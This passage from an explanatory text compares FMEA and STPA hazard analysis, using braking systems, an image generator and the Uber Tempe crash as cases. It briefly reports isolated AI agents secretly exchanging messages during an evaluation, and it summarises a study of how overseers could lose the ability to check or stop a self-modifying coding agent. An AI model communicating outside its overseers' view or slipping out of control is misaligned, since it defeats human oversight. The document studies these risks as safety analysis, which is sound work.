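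The four types of unsafe control action also still apply, but more loosely. The policy sends commands to the drone's motors, and none of them is "avoid obstacle". The analysts use that name for a stretch of flight and classify the avoidance as missing, unnecessary, late or too weak. These labels are useful for describing recorded flights, but they don't explain the drone's behaviour. In ordinary STPA, analysts would next ask why the manoeuvre was too weak, and here the best available answer is that the drone had too little training in wind.

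The study's most serious omission is the rest of the control structure. It ends with a wind limit, but its mission phases don't include anyone who could enforce it. Someone has to measure the wind, decide whether the drone may take off, and recall it if the weather changes. That person needs a forecast or a sensor, and a recall command that still works when the drone is among the trees. An STPA team that drew the operator above the drone would look for these requirements. It wouldn't need to know anything about the controller's weights, and could then use flight tests to set the limit.

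## What does each method find when both are applied to the same system?

The most direct way to compare FMEA and STPA is to apply both to one system and see which hazards each identifies. Few such comparisons have been published, and STPA's developers took part in several of the early ones. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes two of these. In one, researchers compared an STPA of an unmanned cargo spacecraft with the fault tree analysis used in its certification. They reported that the STPA included all the causes in the older analysis and some new ones. In the other, researchers studied a procedure for aircraft changing altitude over the ocean and identified 19 safety requirements that neither official analysis contained. Leveson, one of STPA's developers, co-wrote both studies, so a comparison by other researchers was worthwhile.

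### Two analysts and one collision-avoidance system

Sulaman and colleagues, who had developed neither method, chose a system much like the one in the braking example. It warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. A collision controller estimates the chance of a crash from radar, camera and motion-sensor data. A brake controller then applies the brakes, and a third controller cuts the engine's torque. They assumed simple object detection and mention no learned component, so their study compares the methods on conventional software.

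In *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, Sulaman (2014) examined what happens if any of 14 signals, such as the collision warning and the command to brake, is missing, wrong, early, late, out of sequence or cut short. For the later comparison, a test consultant with more than 20 years' experience carried out the FMEA from the same documents, without looking at the STPA results. He scored severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 5, so the highest possible RPN was 125.

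The STPA produced 22 hazards and the FMEA produced 21 failure modes, each of which the researchers counted as a hazard. The STPA analyst then matched the two lists and sorted the items by type. The FMEA analyst checked this work and added one match.

The paper contains two different figures for the overlap. In the text, 13 hazards are on both lists, 9 only on the STPA list and 8 only on the FMEA list. In the item-by-item table, 11 of the STPA hazards have a match and 11 don't. The figures differ because two of the STPA hazards each match two FMEA rows, so 13 rows correspond to only 11 hazards. The percentages that the paper gives for each type fit the second version. Converted back into numbers, they look like this:

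| Type of hazard | STPA only (11) | FMEA only (8) | Both (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software error | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Component failure | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Component interaction | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| System error | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column adds up to more than its total because one item can have several types.

Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the FMEA identified more component failures than the STPA, but each method found six that the other missed. Component failures make up 75% of the FMEA-only items and 54% of the STPA-only items, percentages that are easy to misread with so few items. Component interactions are the only type for which just one method, STPA, found unique items. STPA's developers would have predicted this difference, but it consists of two items.

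Neither list includes a human error, perhaps because all three controllers in the STPA were machines. Sulaman and colleagues suggest instead that the system doesn't involve much human input, but this seems less likely because the system warns a driver and waits for her to react. An analyst who doesn't draw the driver as a controller has no reason to ask what she might do wrong. In the braking example she is a controller, so an analyst would consider that she might brake late or panic and press the accelerator.

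### What appeared on only one list

The most interesting difference is in unnecessary braking, which accounts for three of the hazards that only STPA found. The causes are a false collision assessment, a false brake signal and a malfunctioning brake system. Analysts found all three by asking what would happen if a signal arrived too early. The FMEA worksheet has no row for a false alarm that triggers the brakes. Its closest entry is a collision-avoidance system that keeps running when it should stop.

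An FMEA can include ghost braking, as the earlier worksheet for the pedestrian detector did. Sulaman and colleagues use false activation of the brakes as an example of a failure mode when they explain the method. But an experienced analyst left it out of his worksheet, perhaps because nothing in the procedure made him consider it for each function.

The FMEA-only rows include a slow operating system, an attacker who pretends to be a sensor, and two failed handovers, one from automatic to manual braking and one in the other direction. The handovers have an RPN of 80, the highest in the worksheet. It is surprising that the STPA omitted them, because its diagram is supposed to draw attention to places where two controllers share the same brakes. The attack has the lowest RPN, 15, because the analyst considered it very unlikely. The researchers note that the RPN could be misleading in such cases.

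Sulaman and colleagues hypothesise that STPA helps analysts with limited experience find a complete set of catastrophic hazards. Their comparison counts against this, because five of the eight FMEA-only rows have the highest severity score. Seven of the eleven STPA-only hazards also have the STPA's worst rating, "catastrophic". On these figures, a team using either method alone would have missed something serious.

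These figures depend on the matching, though, and some of it is doubtful:

- The FMEA has a row for errors by the radar and camera, and the STPA has a hazard for incorrect input from object detection. The researchers count these as two separate finds.
- They match the FMEA's "display of warning fails" with a warning that stops too soon. The STPA's missing warning, which seems closer, has no match.
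- The FMEA has a row for automatic brakes that fail to activate properly, and the STPA has a hazard for a missing brake signal. These have no match either.

Pairing these items would reduce the STPA-only hazards from 11 to 8 and the FMEA-only hazards from 8 to 6. Other readers might make different changes. For example, frequent restarts of the whole system are currently matched with a missing signal to apply the brakes, but a reader could reasonably separate them.

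The causes differ more clearly than the hazards do. For a missing collision warning, the STPA lists an inadequate assessment algorithm, an incomplete process model, a broken indicator and a delayed message, among others. For a failed warning display, the FMEA lists only "software defect", which appears as a possible cause in 17 of its 21 rows. The FMEA can therefore identify software errors, contrary to the claim Sulaman and colleagues found in several papers favourable to STPA that traditional methods cannot. But a developer can't do much with the entry "software defect", and the STPA gives her more places to look.

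Some of the STPA's extra detail is repetition, since some kind of communication problem appears under 18 of its 22 hazards. For object detection, the STPA lists broken sensors and bad communication as causes, and the FMEA lists defective software or devices. Neither analysis includes the cause that matters most in the braking example, a detector that works as built but doesn't recognise the person in front of it.

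### Three stages of an image generator

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both methods, unchanged, to three stages of the development and use of a text-to-image product, which contains a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. They looked for social and ethical problems as well as technical ones. Their information about the product came from interviews with developers and workshops with artists.

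| Stage | What the FMEA covered | Failure modes | What the STPA covered | UCAs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | Six filtering steps | 22 | Four commands involving two teams and the automatic filters | 22 |
| Combining the model with its filters | Filtering prompts, generating images, filtering images | 14 | Six commands from two teams to the model and its filters | 16 |
| Use by an artist | Entering a prompt, generating images, choosing one | 11 | A client's instructions, the artist's prompts, the finished video's message to viewers | 9 |

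Both analyses of the training data identified a problem that Rismani and colleagues had not seen discussed elsewhere. A filter meant to remove non-English text can also remove English words that are new or that only some social groups use. The model then can't learn to draw what those words describe. New words often come from marginalised groups, so artists from these groups could find the product less useful than others do. The FMEA lists this as a failure of the filtering step, while the STPA lists it under the product team's command to design the filter.

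Only the STPA included a problem between two teams. A "responsible ML" team decides what the filters should remove, and a product team builds them. If the first team sends its requirements too late, the product team may prepare the training data without the necessary filters. The equivalent in the braking example would be a safety engineer asking for more dusk scenes after the retraining team has trained the new detector. Rismani and colleagues point out that published work rarely covers such problems, partly because companies treat their internal processes as confidential.

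The FMEA of the training data missed the possibility of a late message between teams because it started with the first filter, after somebody had already set the requirements. An FMEA can start earlier. The ML FMEA template begins with data requests and includes late data as a failure mode. The STPA made the analyst draw the two teams and the command between them, then ask a standard set of questions, including whether the command could come too late.

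The difference in scope is even clearer in the third stage, where the artist is a film-maker preparing a storyboard for a client. Five of the nine UCAs concern either the client's instructions to the film-maker or the video's message to its viewers. For example, the client might give unclear requirements, or the video might spread misinformation. The FMEA covered only the three steps in between, so these five couldn't have appeared in it.

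The FMEA also produced scores, which the STPA did not. The analyst gave sensitive data that gets past an inadequate filter an RPN of 315, compared with 80 for sensitive data that nobody filters, because they judged the inadequate filter to be more common and harder to notice. The usual objections to multiplying scores apply, but these two rows could still help a team that would otherwise have worried only about having no filter.

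Rismani and colleagues present the results as a proof of concept. One author led all six analyses, which took 10 to 12 hours each, and three co-authors commented on them. None of the authors had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and the interviewed developers supplied information but didn't take part in the analyses. The lists are also incomplete. In the first stage, for example, the STPA covered only four of the six commands in the diagram.

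The results were checked only against published literature. This can confirm problems that have already been reported, but it can't show whether an unreported problem is a new discovery or a mistake. Readers can't easily check the totals either, because the appendix prints the same eight UCAs for the first two stages, although the text gives 22 and 16.

### Comparisons that mix up the method and the system

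*Comprehensive Concept-Phase System Safety Analysis for Hybrid-Electric Vehicles Utilizing Automated Driving Functions* (Knopf, 2019) is a master's thesis on a hybrid car built at Colorado State University. Knopf applied both a design FMEA and an STPA to the car's lane-keeping system and derived 189 requirements. He applied only a design FMEA to the adaptive cruise control and derived 86. He takes the difference as evidence of STPA's value and recommends an STPA of the cruise control as well.

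The numbers are weak evidence for the recommendation, though it may still be sensible. Lane keeping and cruise control are different systems, and one may need more requirements than the other. The 189 requirements come from both methods combined, so the total doesn't show how many the STPA added. A second FMEA by a fresh analyst might have added some too. The lane-keeping analysis also covered two alternative designs, with 20 requirements for steering with the brakes and 17 for steering with the power steering.

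One of Knopf's STPA entries is more informative than the totals. It describes a driver who knows that lane keeping should be on but doesn't know how to start it, so the car needs a simple, clearly explained way to start it. Both lists in the collision-avoidance study lacked this kind of human problem. Knopf's analysis found it because it treated starting the system as one of the driver's control actions.

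Sun and Li (2021), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, also study automatic emergency braking, but compare STPA and FMEA with HAZOP and FRAM. Analysts use FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, to study how ordinary variations in several functions can combine. Sun and Li evaluate all four methods with a theory of why people accept and use new technology. This is a reasonable way to study whether engineers would adopt a method, but a method that is easy to use can still miss a serious hazard.

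### Why do the counts mislead?

Across the three stages of the image generator, FMEA found 47 failure modes and STPA found 47 UCAs. These totals aren't directly comparable, because one failure mode can lead to several UCAs and one UCA can have several causes. In the braking example, the failure mode "the detector misses a pedestrian" can make the brake controller omit its command, give it late or end it too soon, which are three UCAs. The UCA "does not command full braking" can result from a failure of the camera, the detector, the tracker or the brake controller itself, which would take up at least four rows in an FMEA.

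The size of an item also varies within each method. For example, merging rows in the table of contexts for the braking command reduces its 14 UCAs to five without losing anything. In the collision-avoidance STPA, a failure to reduce the engine's torque counts as three hazards because the car has three ways to reduce it. Under Leveson and Thomas's definition, most of the 22 "hazards" are faulty signals that could lead to a hazard, and nearly all of them would come under H-1 or H-2 in the braking example.

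The choice of analyst causes a different problem. In the study by Sulaman and colleagues, the person who did the STPA had at most five years' experience, while the person who did the FMEA had more than 20. If the more experienced analyst had done the STPA, he might have included the failed handovers. Rismani and colleagues used the same person for both, so she already knew the results of the first analysis when she did the second. Both of her lists include the filter that removes new English words, which she may have found separately with each method or carried over from one list to the other.

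Finally, nobody has a complete list of the real hazards in either system, so researchers can't calculate what share of them each method found or how many of the listed items are irrelevant. Sulaman and colleagues define an effective method as one that identifies many relevant hazards and few irrelevant ones, but they don't report how many were irrelevant. Comparing only the total number of hazards would favor a method that made analysts write down every imaginable problem.

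The overlap might seem to offer a way round this. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Applied to the collision-avoidance study, the same reasoning gives:

Missed by both = (STPA only × FMEA only) / found by both = 11 × 8 / 11 = 8

With the three extra pairings suggested earlier, the estimate falls to 8 × 6 / 14, or about 3. Reconsidering three matches more than halves the estimate, so it isn't much use. The calculation also assumes that the two analysts found hazards independently and that every hazard was equally easy to find. But they read the same documents, and neither listed any mistakes by the driver, so the true number is probably higher than either estimate.

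### What can the comparisons support?

Individual findings are better evidence than totals, especially when it is clear how the analyst reached them. STPA required the analysts to ask whether each command could come too early or too late. Asking about early commands led them to identify unwanted braking in one study, and asking about late commands led to the requirements about delayed filtering in the other. An FMEA analyst can record the same problems but must first think of them as failure modes.

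Going through a system part by part, as in FMEA, can catch components that an STPA might miss. In the collision-avoidance study, the FMEA analyst gave the operating system its own row because it was one of the components. The operating system doesn't correspond to any of the 14 signals, so it was easy to leave out of the STPA. STPA does allow slow software as a cause of a late command, and the study's STPA list includes delayed communication many times, but the operating system never appears there.

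This makes it plausible that each method adds something to the other, as Sulaman and colleagues conclude. It also counts against the spacecraft study's stronger claim that an STPA contains everything in the older analyses and more. However, two people using the same method might also have produced only partly overlapping lists. Neither study included a second FMEA or a second STPA of the same system, so some of the apparent benefit of using two methods may come from using two people or analysing the system twice.

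Sulaman and colleagues propose a better test, in which teams of three or four analysts each apply one method to the same system. They also suggest that experienced analysts compile a comprehensive list of hazards as a benchmark. With several teams for each method, researchers could see whether two FMEAs differ as much as an FMEA and an STPA do. Someone outside the teams should match the findings without knowing which method produced each list.

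## Which hazards of many interacting parts do the two methods miss?

Both methods divide an analysis into small entries. An FMEA team considers one failure per row, and STPA analysts consider one control action at a time, although the scenario that explains it can include several causes. Some hazards don't fit in one entry because they come from a combination of small problems, a cause that several parts share, or a change that takes years. Others involve people or connections that nobody included in the analysis.

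### Parts that meet their specifications

Thomas draws two overlapping circles, one for scenarios that begin with a failure and one for unsafe scenarios. An FMEA team examines only the scenarios in the first circle that a single failure can start. It spends some of that effort on failures that can't hurt anyone, and its table omits unsafe scenarios in which every part does what its specification requires.

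One of Thomas's examples is the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Workers reported that a pressure test had succeeded when oil was already seeping into the well. Earlier tests had clogged a pipe, so a key instrument gave an invalid reading. The workers had followed the required procedure and didn't know the reading was invalid. An FMEA could have a row for the clogged pipe, and the team might then try to keep the pipe clear. But the team could easily overlook that the crew had no way to tell whether the reading was valid. STPA analysts would look for that gap in the second step, when they check where each controller gets its information. Thomas admits that his account greatly simplifies the accident.

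### Several small errors at once

Suppose a car travelling at 72 km/h needs 25 metres to stop, and its detector first finds a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. This leaves 15 metres to spare, but four small problems use it up:

- The camera delivers its image 0.1 seconds late, which costs 2 metres.
- The tracker takes 0.3 seconds to confirm the detection, which costs 6 metres.
- The brakes take 0.2 seconds to build up pressure, which costs 4 metres.
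- Worn but legal tyres add 4 metres to the stopping distance.

The total is 16 metres, so the car hits the pedestrian. No three of these problems would have caused the collision. In an FMEA, each problem would have its own row, and each row would correctly show that the car stops in time.

Examining combinations of failure modes would take too long even with a fairly short worksheet. The three FMEAs of the image generator contained 47 failure modes, which make 47 × 46 / 2 = 1,081 pairs. At five minutes a pair, examining them would take 90 hours, compared with 30 to 36 hours for the original three analyses. Pairs also wouldn't be enough, because in the braking example a collision happens only when all four causes occur together. The 47 failure modes make 178,365 groups of four.

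STPA can record this hazard, because "commands full braking too late" is one of the standard types of unsafe control action, and its scenario can list all four problems. But STPA has no step in which analysts add up the delays, so they might write down the slow tracker, accept it as the explanation and never learn that the total exceeds 15 metres. A timing calculation or a track test would show this more reliably.

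### A common cause

Adding a second pedestrian detector helps much less if it tends to miss the same people as the first. Suppose each detector misses 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time, or one pedestrian in 10,000. But if the second detector misses half of the people that the first one misses, both miss 0.5 × 1% = 0.5% of pedestrians, or 50 in 10,000. The second detector then only halves the number of misses, while engineers who assumed independence would have expected a hundredfold reduction.

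Shared training data can cause this kind of overlap. If engineers trained both detectors on the same daytime drives, both may have trouble detecting people in dark coats at dusk, even if their networks have quite different designs.

An FMEA can make the problem look smaller than it is. The analyst fills in each detector's row assuming that everything else works, so the effect listed for a missed pedestrian is that the other detector finds them. Both rows could get a low severity score, and neither would include the dark coat that makes both detectors fail.

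STPA analysts have a better chance of noticing the connection. If their diagram shows one retraining team supplying both detectors, they can trace two wrong reports back to the same gap in the data. But they can't tell from the diagram whether the detectors share 5% of their misses or half of them. The team has to run both detectors on the same images and count the shared misses.

The common cause can also be a person's mistaken belief. Thomas cites the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where operators didn't know that steam was forming in the reactor core and switched off both the main and the emergency cooling pumps. An analyst who treated the two sets of pumps as independent safeguards would have badly underestimated the risk. An analyst using STPA would trace both commands back to the operators' process model.

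### Slow change

A worksheet describes a system at one moment, but a workplace can become more dangerous without any particular event to record. Thomas describes a loop in which a low accident rate makes people complacent, managers cut budgets and oversight, and accidents become more frequent again.

In his account of the 2005 explosion in Texas City, operators released hydrocarbons through a stack into the open air instead of using the required venting system. Supervisors had encouraged this because it made start-up much faster, and it had worked many times before. An FMEA could include the row "operator bypasses the venting system", but its occurrence score would become less accurate each time the shortcut succeeded. An STPA could also show the supervisors' instruction as an unsafe control action.

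An STPA diagram can also become outdated. A driver who trusts her car more each month may eventually stop watching for pedestrians at dusk, while the diagram still shows her as an attentive controller. Analysts can write a loss scenario for this in advance, but someone has to check whether it is happening.

### People, connections and companies outside the model

FMEA rows come from a list of parts or steps, and STPA control actions come from arrows on a diagram. Anything missing from the list or the diagram is likely to be missing from the results.

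*Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) gives the example of a database of more than 100,000 road-sign images, many of them mislabelled. Its curators never expected anyone to use it in a safety-critical product. Engineers train a car's sign detector on it, and some errors remain because the database is too large to check completely by hand. The car later fails to recognise a stop sign from a certain angle. An FMEA of the data could have a row for wrong labels. An STPA could show the curators as a source of information, but the method doesn't require analysts to include people outside the company who don't know that the car exists.

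Analysts can also leave a connection out of their diagram. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. If analysts had drawn such agents without arrows between them, their analysis would have missed these messages.

Harms that build up across several companies are even harder to catch. Suppose five carmakers buy the same detector, and each gets two reports a month of missed pedestrians carrying umbrellas. Ten reports would suggest a pattern, but each carmaker sees only two, which could easily be chance. The detector's supplier could add the problem to its own FMEA, or STPA analysts could draw a regulator above all five carmakers and ask what feedback it needs. Either analysis requires somebody whose job extends beyond one carmaker. Ryan Conmy and colleagues also describe the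 "problem of many hands", in which so many developers, suppliers, managers and regulators influence a product that nobody can document all the decisions affecting its safety.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own experimental driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, includes a record of the last few seconds:

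| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle outside the car's path | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately an unknown object and a vehicle | Continued at about 45 mph |
| 2.6 | A bicycle outside the car's path | Continued |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Held back emergency braking for one second |
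| 0.2 | The same | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator had been looking down for about five of the previous six seconds, while her phone streamed a television show. Investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car, and its software had reported no sensor or system failures.

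The next table shows where the contributing factors and the design decisions that the NTSB criticised fit in the two methods. Some placements are debatable.

| Factor | FMEA row? | STPA step? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator was not watching the road | Yes, as "operator does not take over" | 3: the operator does not brake |
| The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian | Yes, as a wrong output | 4: wrong process model |
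| The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed | Doubtful, because the software worked as designed | 4: wrong process model |
| The software did not expect people to cross away from a crosswalk | Doubtful, for the same reason | 4: wrong process model |
| The software delayed hard braking, and never used it merely to soften a collision | Doubtful, for the same reason | 3: braking too late or not at all |
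| Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking | Only if the team treats its absence as a failure | 2: two controllers for the same brakes |
| Uber had removed the second operator from its cars | No, because this was a staffing decision | 2, if the team updates the diagram |
| Uber rarely checked videos of its operators and did too little to prevent inattention | Yes, in a process FMEA that includes supervision | 2 and 4: missing feedback to managers |
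| Uber had a poor safety culture and weak risk assessment | No | No single step |
| Arizona did not review companies' test plans | No, because the state is not part of the car or the testing process | 2, if the diagram includes the state |
| The pedestrian, possibly impaired by drugs, crossed in front of the car | No, because she is not a part or a step | 3: part of the context |

Uber's safety culture doesn't fit either method well. The NTSB considered it the source of the company's weak risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its failure to deal with their inattention. It was therefore a common cause of all three, but it was neither a failed part, which analysts would list in FMEA, nor a command, which they would examine in STPA. STPA analysts could still record some of its effects, such as the lack of a manager responsible solely for assessing the risks of testing.

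Most of the other factors fit into STPA, but the table doesn't show how much they depended on one another. Uber held back emergency braking because it feared false alarms, and relied on the operator to take over. It didn't warn her when the one-second delay began. It also switched off Volvo's braking system and, about five months before the crash, began using one operator per car instead of two. Each of these decisions made safety depend more on the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely checked whether she was watching the road.

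The braking rules also interacted. The software limited how quickly the car's braking could build up. By a rough calculation, if the car had started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact under this limit, it would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph. With the looser limit that Uber introduced after the crash, and the same maximum braking, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. Removing only the delay would have helped very little. An FMEA team that considered the delay in one row and the limit in another could easily have missed this interaction.

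Volvo's system might have made a bigger difference. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible because the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from both, and because their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. The shared brakes would be easy to see on an STPA diagram. The radar interference would be easier to miss, because the diagram shows commands and feedback rather than radio waves.

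### Would anyone have found these factors before the crash?

The table shows what an analyst could have recorded. A team at Uber in 2017 might not have thought of all these factors, because a factor is much easier to place after investigators have identified it.

Some of the warning signs were clear. Uber's operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks and were trained for this, but the software didn't allow for it. However, Uber's test cars had been involved in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and none involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the test car. The cars had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. An FMEA team that based its occurrence scores on this record might well have given more attention to unnecessary braking, which the one-second delay was meant to reduce.

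Two published comparisons analysed the crash after it happened, so they are better evidence of what the methods can represent than of what they would have predicted. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton (2019) applied eight methods to the crash, including fault trees, FRAM and an accident-investigation method based on STAMP. He argues that older methods such as fault trees tend to lead investigators towards faulty components and human error. Ryan Conmy and colleagues considered the bow-tie method, in which analysts draw a hazardous event with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. They concluded that it would have left out several roles and causes that the NTSB later identified.

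### Three methods for one coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues looked for hazards in advance by studying an imaginary but typical AI company that uses an agent to write and change its own software. The loss that concerned them most was that people in the company might no longer be able to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

They set FMEA aside because it lists the failures of individual components and is less suited to risks that arise from interactions. They rejected fault trees and bow-ties for a similar reason, and because a gradual loss of control may have no identifiable starting event. They also decided against estimating probabilities, since there are no past catastrophes of this kind from which to calculate a rate. Instead they used three methods:

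| Method | What the analysts examine | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) | An early description of who should control what | Important decisions with nobody named to make them |
| STPA | The control structure | Correct decisions that come too late |
| FRAM | Ordinary variation in how people and systems work | Safeguards that weaken although nothing has failed |

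The STECA used a description of the company assembled from published safety policies, laws and other documents, and revealed about 50 gaps. For example, the documents name somebody who can expand the use of a model, but nobody who can restrict it. Several rules have people or software to enforce them, but the documents name nobody to keep the rules up to date. This doesn't prove that AI companies lack such people, because a company may not have published their roles.

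With STPA, they found scenarios in which the safety team decides to stop an agent but acts too late. The approval procedure may be slow, or the warning may wait in a queue. As in Tempe, the order and timing of events can be dangerous even if every component works.

For the FRAM, they divided the work into six functions, including writing code, reviewing it, monitoring the agent and setting policy. They described what each function needs and produces, then considered what would happen if several functions varied at once, each within its acceptable range. In one resulting pattern, all the safeguards weaken together because the same policies and the same pressure to work quickly affect them all. This combines slow change with a common cause, two kinds of hazard that are hard to fit into an FMEA row. Another pattern begins when the company replaces the model, because monitoring tuned to the old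 model may not suit the new one.

These hazards are plausible, but the study didn't confirm that any of them occur. FRAM requires analysts to watch how people actually work, and Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the safeguards, so it may not suit an agent that is. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also report discarding two early patterns, one because it was unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software-quality management.

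The study didn't include an FMEA, so it can't show which of these hazards an FMEA would have missed. For example, a process FMEA of code review could reasonably include "review happens too late". The boundary of the analysis was also a single company, with society treated as a separate, higher-level stakeholder. This keeps the analysis manageable but leaves out harms that build up across several developers.

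### Which pedestrians will the detector miss?

STPA also has limits when a component has learned its behaviour from data, because it doesn't tell analysts which inputs cause mistakes or how often the mistakes occur. Analysts can record that the detector gave the brake controller wrong information about the road, but this covers almost every mistake a detector can make.

In Tempe, the entry "the software does not recognise a person ahead" would have been correct, but engineers could not have learned from it that the software would classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle within a few seconds. They could have discovered this by testing the software with people pushing bicycles, but only if somebody had thought of that test.

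Random testing may not be enough, because an overall miss rate can hide frequent misses in a small group, such as people at dusk. If one pedestrian in 1,000 is pushing a bicycle, missing every such pedestrian adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate.

FMEA analysts also have to think of the bicycle before they can add a row for it. They then have to estimate how often the failure occurs and whether the existing tests would reveal it. An STPA team can complete every step without answering either question.

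### How FMEA's defenders can reply

Much of this criticism concerns an FMEA of separate components, but teams can also analyse a whole system or a process, as Rismani and colleagues point out. A team that treated "avoid people on the road" as a function of the whole car could list "does not brake for someone outside a crosswalk" as a failure mode, even if the software met its own specification. Several of the doubtful entries in the Tempe table would then become causes of a legitimate failure. The team would still have to imagine how the parts interact, which Rismani and colleagues consider the weakness of dividing a system up. STPA analysts, by contrast, draw those interactions before they look for hazards.

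Defenders can also reply that FMEA can be used alongside fault trees, which were made for analyzing combinations of failures. A fault tree for the Tempe car would have had three conditions under an AND gate: Uber's software doesn't brake in time, Volvo's system doesn't brake, and the operator doesn't brake. The tree would make it obvious that switching off Volvo's system leaves only two safeguards.

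Engineers can use common-cause analysis to look for shared causes that could defeat several safeguards together. They can also measure the overlap, often with the beta factor, which is the share of a part's failures that also affect its backup. In the example of the two detectors, the beta factor is 0.5, and including it gives the correct figure of 0.5%.

A fixed factor works less well when one safeguard changes how another behaves. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when those failures are rare. Suppose a test car needs help once every 10,000 km and its operator fails to respond 10% of the time, so there is one unhandled emergency every 100,000 km. Engineers then improve the software so that it needs help only once every 50,000 km. If the operator becomes less attentive and fails to respond half the time, there is still one unhandled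 emergency every 100,000 km. A fault tree with the old 10% figure would show a fivefold improvement.

Thomas accepts that fault trees can combine failures, but objects that analysts have no systematic way to find the branches. He reproduces part of a real fault tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. It includes the cases where no alert appears and where the air traffic controller dismisses the alert as false, but omits the case where the controller doesn't notice the alert. An STPA analyst who had included the air traffic controller in the diagram would probably have asked about this. But analysts can also forget to include someone, as in the STPA of a car's collision-avoidance system that left out the driver.

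## How can the two methods be combined?

STPA identifies dangerous situations but doesn't prioritize them, while FMEA prioritizes only failures that somebody has already thought of. The simplest way to combine them is to do an STPA and then an FMEA of the parts that appear in its scenarios. Another is to use failure modes as causes in STPA's last step. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA*, do this at the carmaker BYD and also grade each unsafe control action with the car industry's usual risk assessment. Mallya's master's thesis, *Using STPA in an ISO 26262 compliant process* (2015), had already tried such grades on the battery of a hybrid car. At Siemens, Zeller, in *Combining functional safety and SOTIF Analysis using Component Fault and Deficiency Trees*, puts failures and functional insufficiencies into one diagram.

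| Design | Source | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA, then FMEA | Rismani and colleagues, on the order | Losses, hazards, control structure | Loss scenarios, then scored rows for the parts in them |
| Failure modes as causes in STPA | Zhong and colleagues | UCAs; a list of what can go wrong in each part of the control loop | Causes, each with a safety requirement |
| STPA with the car industry's risk grades | Mallya; Zhong and colleagues | UCAs; driving situations | UCAs with a risk grade |
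| One shared tree | Zeller | Failures, functional insufficiencies, hazards | A diagram of how the causes lead to each hazard |

### STPA first, then FMEA

Rismani and colleagues advise teams to start STPA earlier in development, because the way a system's parts interact is harder to change later. In the braking example, the STPA shows that the brake controller gets no signal when the driver presses the pedal. Engineers can add that signal easily while the design is still a drawing. An FMEA of the brake calliper can wait until the calliper is designed.

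Doing the STPA first can also shorten the FMEA. Suppose the braking system has 60 functions and the loss scenarios involve 18 of them. The team could write full rows for those 18 first, since it already knows how their failures could hurt someone.

But skipping the other 42 functions would be a mistake. In the collision-avoidance study by Sulaman and colleagues, the slow operating system appeared only in the FMEA. If the analyst had limited his worksheet to parts in the STPA, neither analysis would have included it. One short row for each remaining function would reduce this risk without much work.

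The FMEA can also reveal gaps in the STPA. If the worksheet lists "a box in the wrong place" and no loss scenario covers it, the analysts should add one. VDA recommends this kind of loop, in which findings from later development phases feed into the earlier analyses.

VDA also describes a quicker filter, called criticality and prioritization analysis, for deciding which functions need an FMEA. Its example rates traffic-sign recognition on eleven lines, nine of which come out as high priority. If most functions in a car scored like this, the filter would exclude few of them.

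### Failure modes as causes in STPA

Zhong and colleagues divide a control loop into ten elements: a controller, an actuator, a sensor, the controlled process, the four links between these, other controllers acting on the same process, and outside inputs to the process. Their analysts apply a list of guide words to each element in turn to find what could go wrong. This resembles an FMEA, except that every cause has to lead to a UCA that the analysts have already found.

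One of their UCAs is that a self-driving system doesn't steer when the road curves. These are some of the causes they list, slightly shortened:

| Element | Cause | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Its hardware fails | Failure |
| Controller | Its decision model had too little training data | Functional insufficiency |
| Sensor | Strong backlight keeps the camera from capturing the road | Functional insufficiency |
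| Link from the sensor | A connector comes loose | Failure |
| Another controller | The stability system brakes individual wheels and turns the car against the steering | Conflict between two commands |

An ordinary FMEA would probably include the hardware failure and the loose connector. An analyst examining one part at a time could easily miss the conflict between braking and steering, because both systems work as designed.

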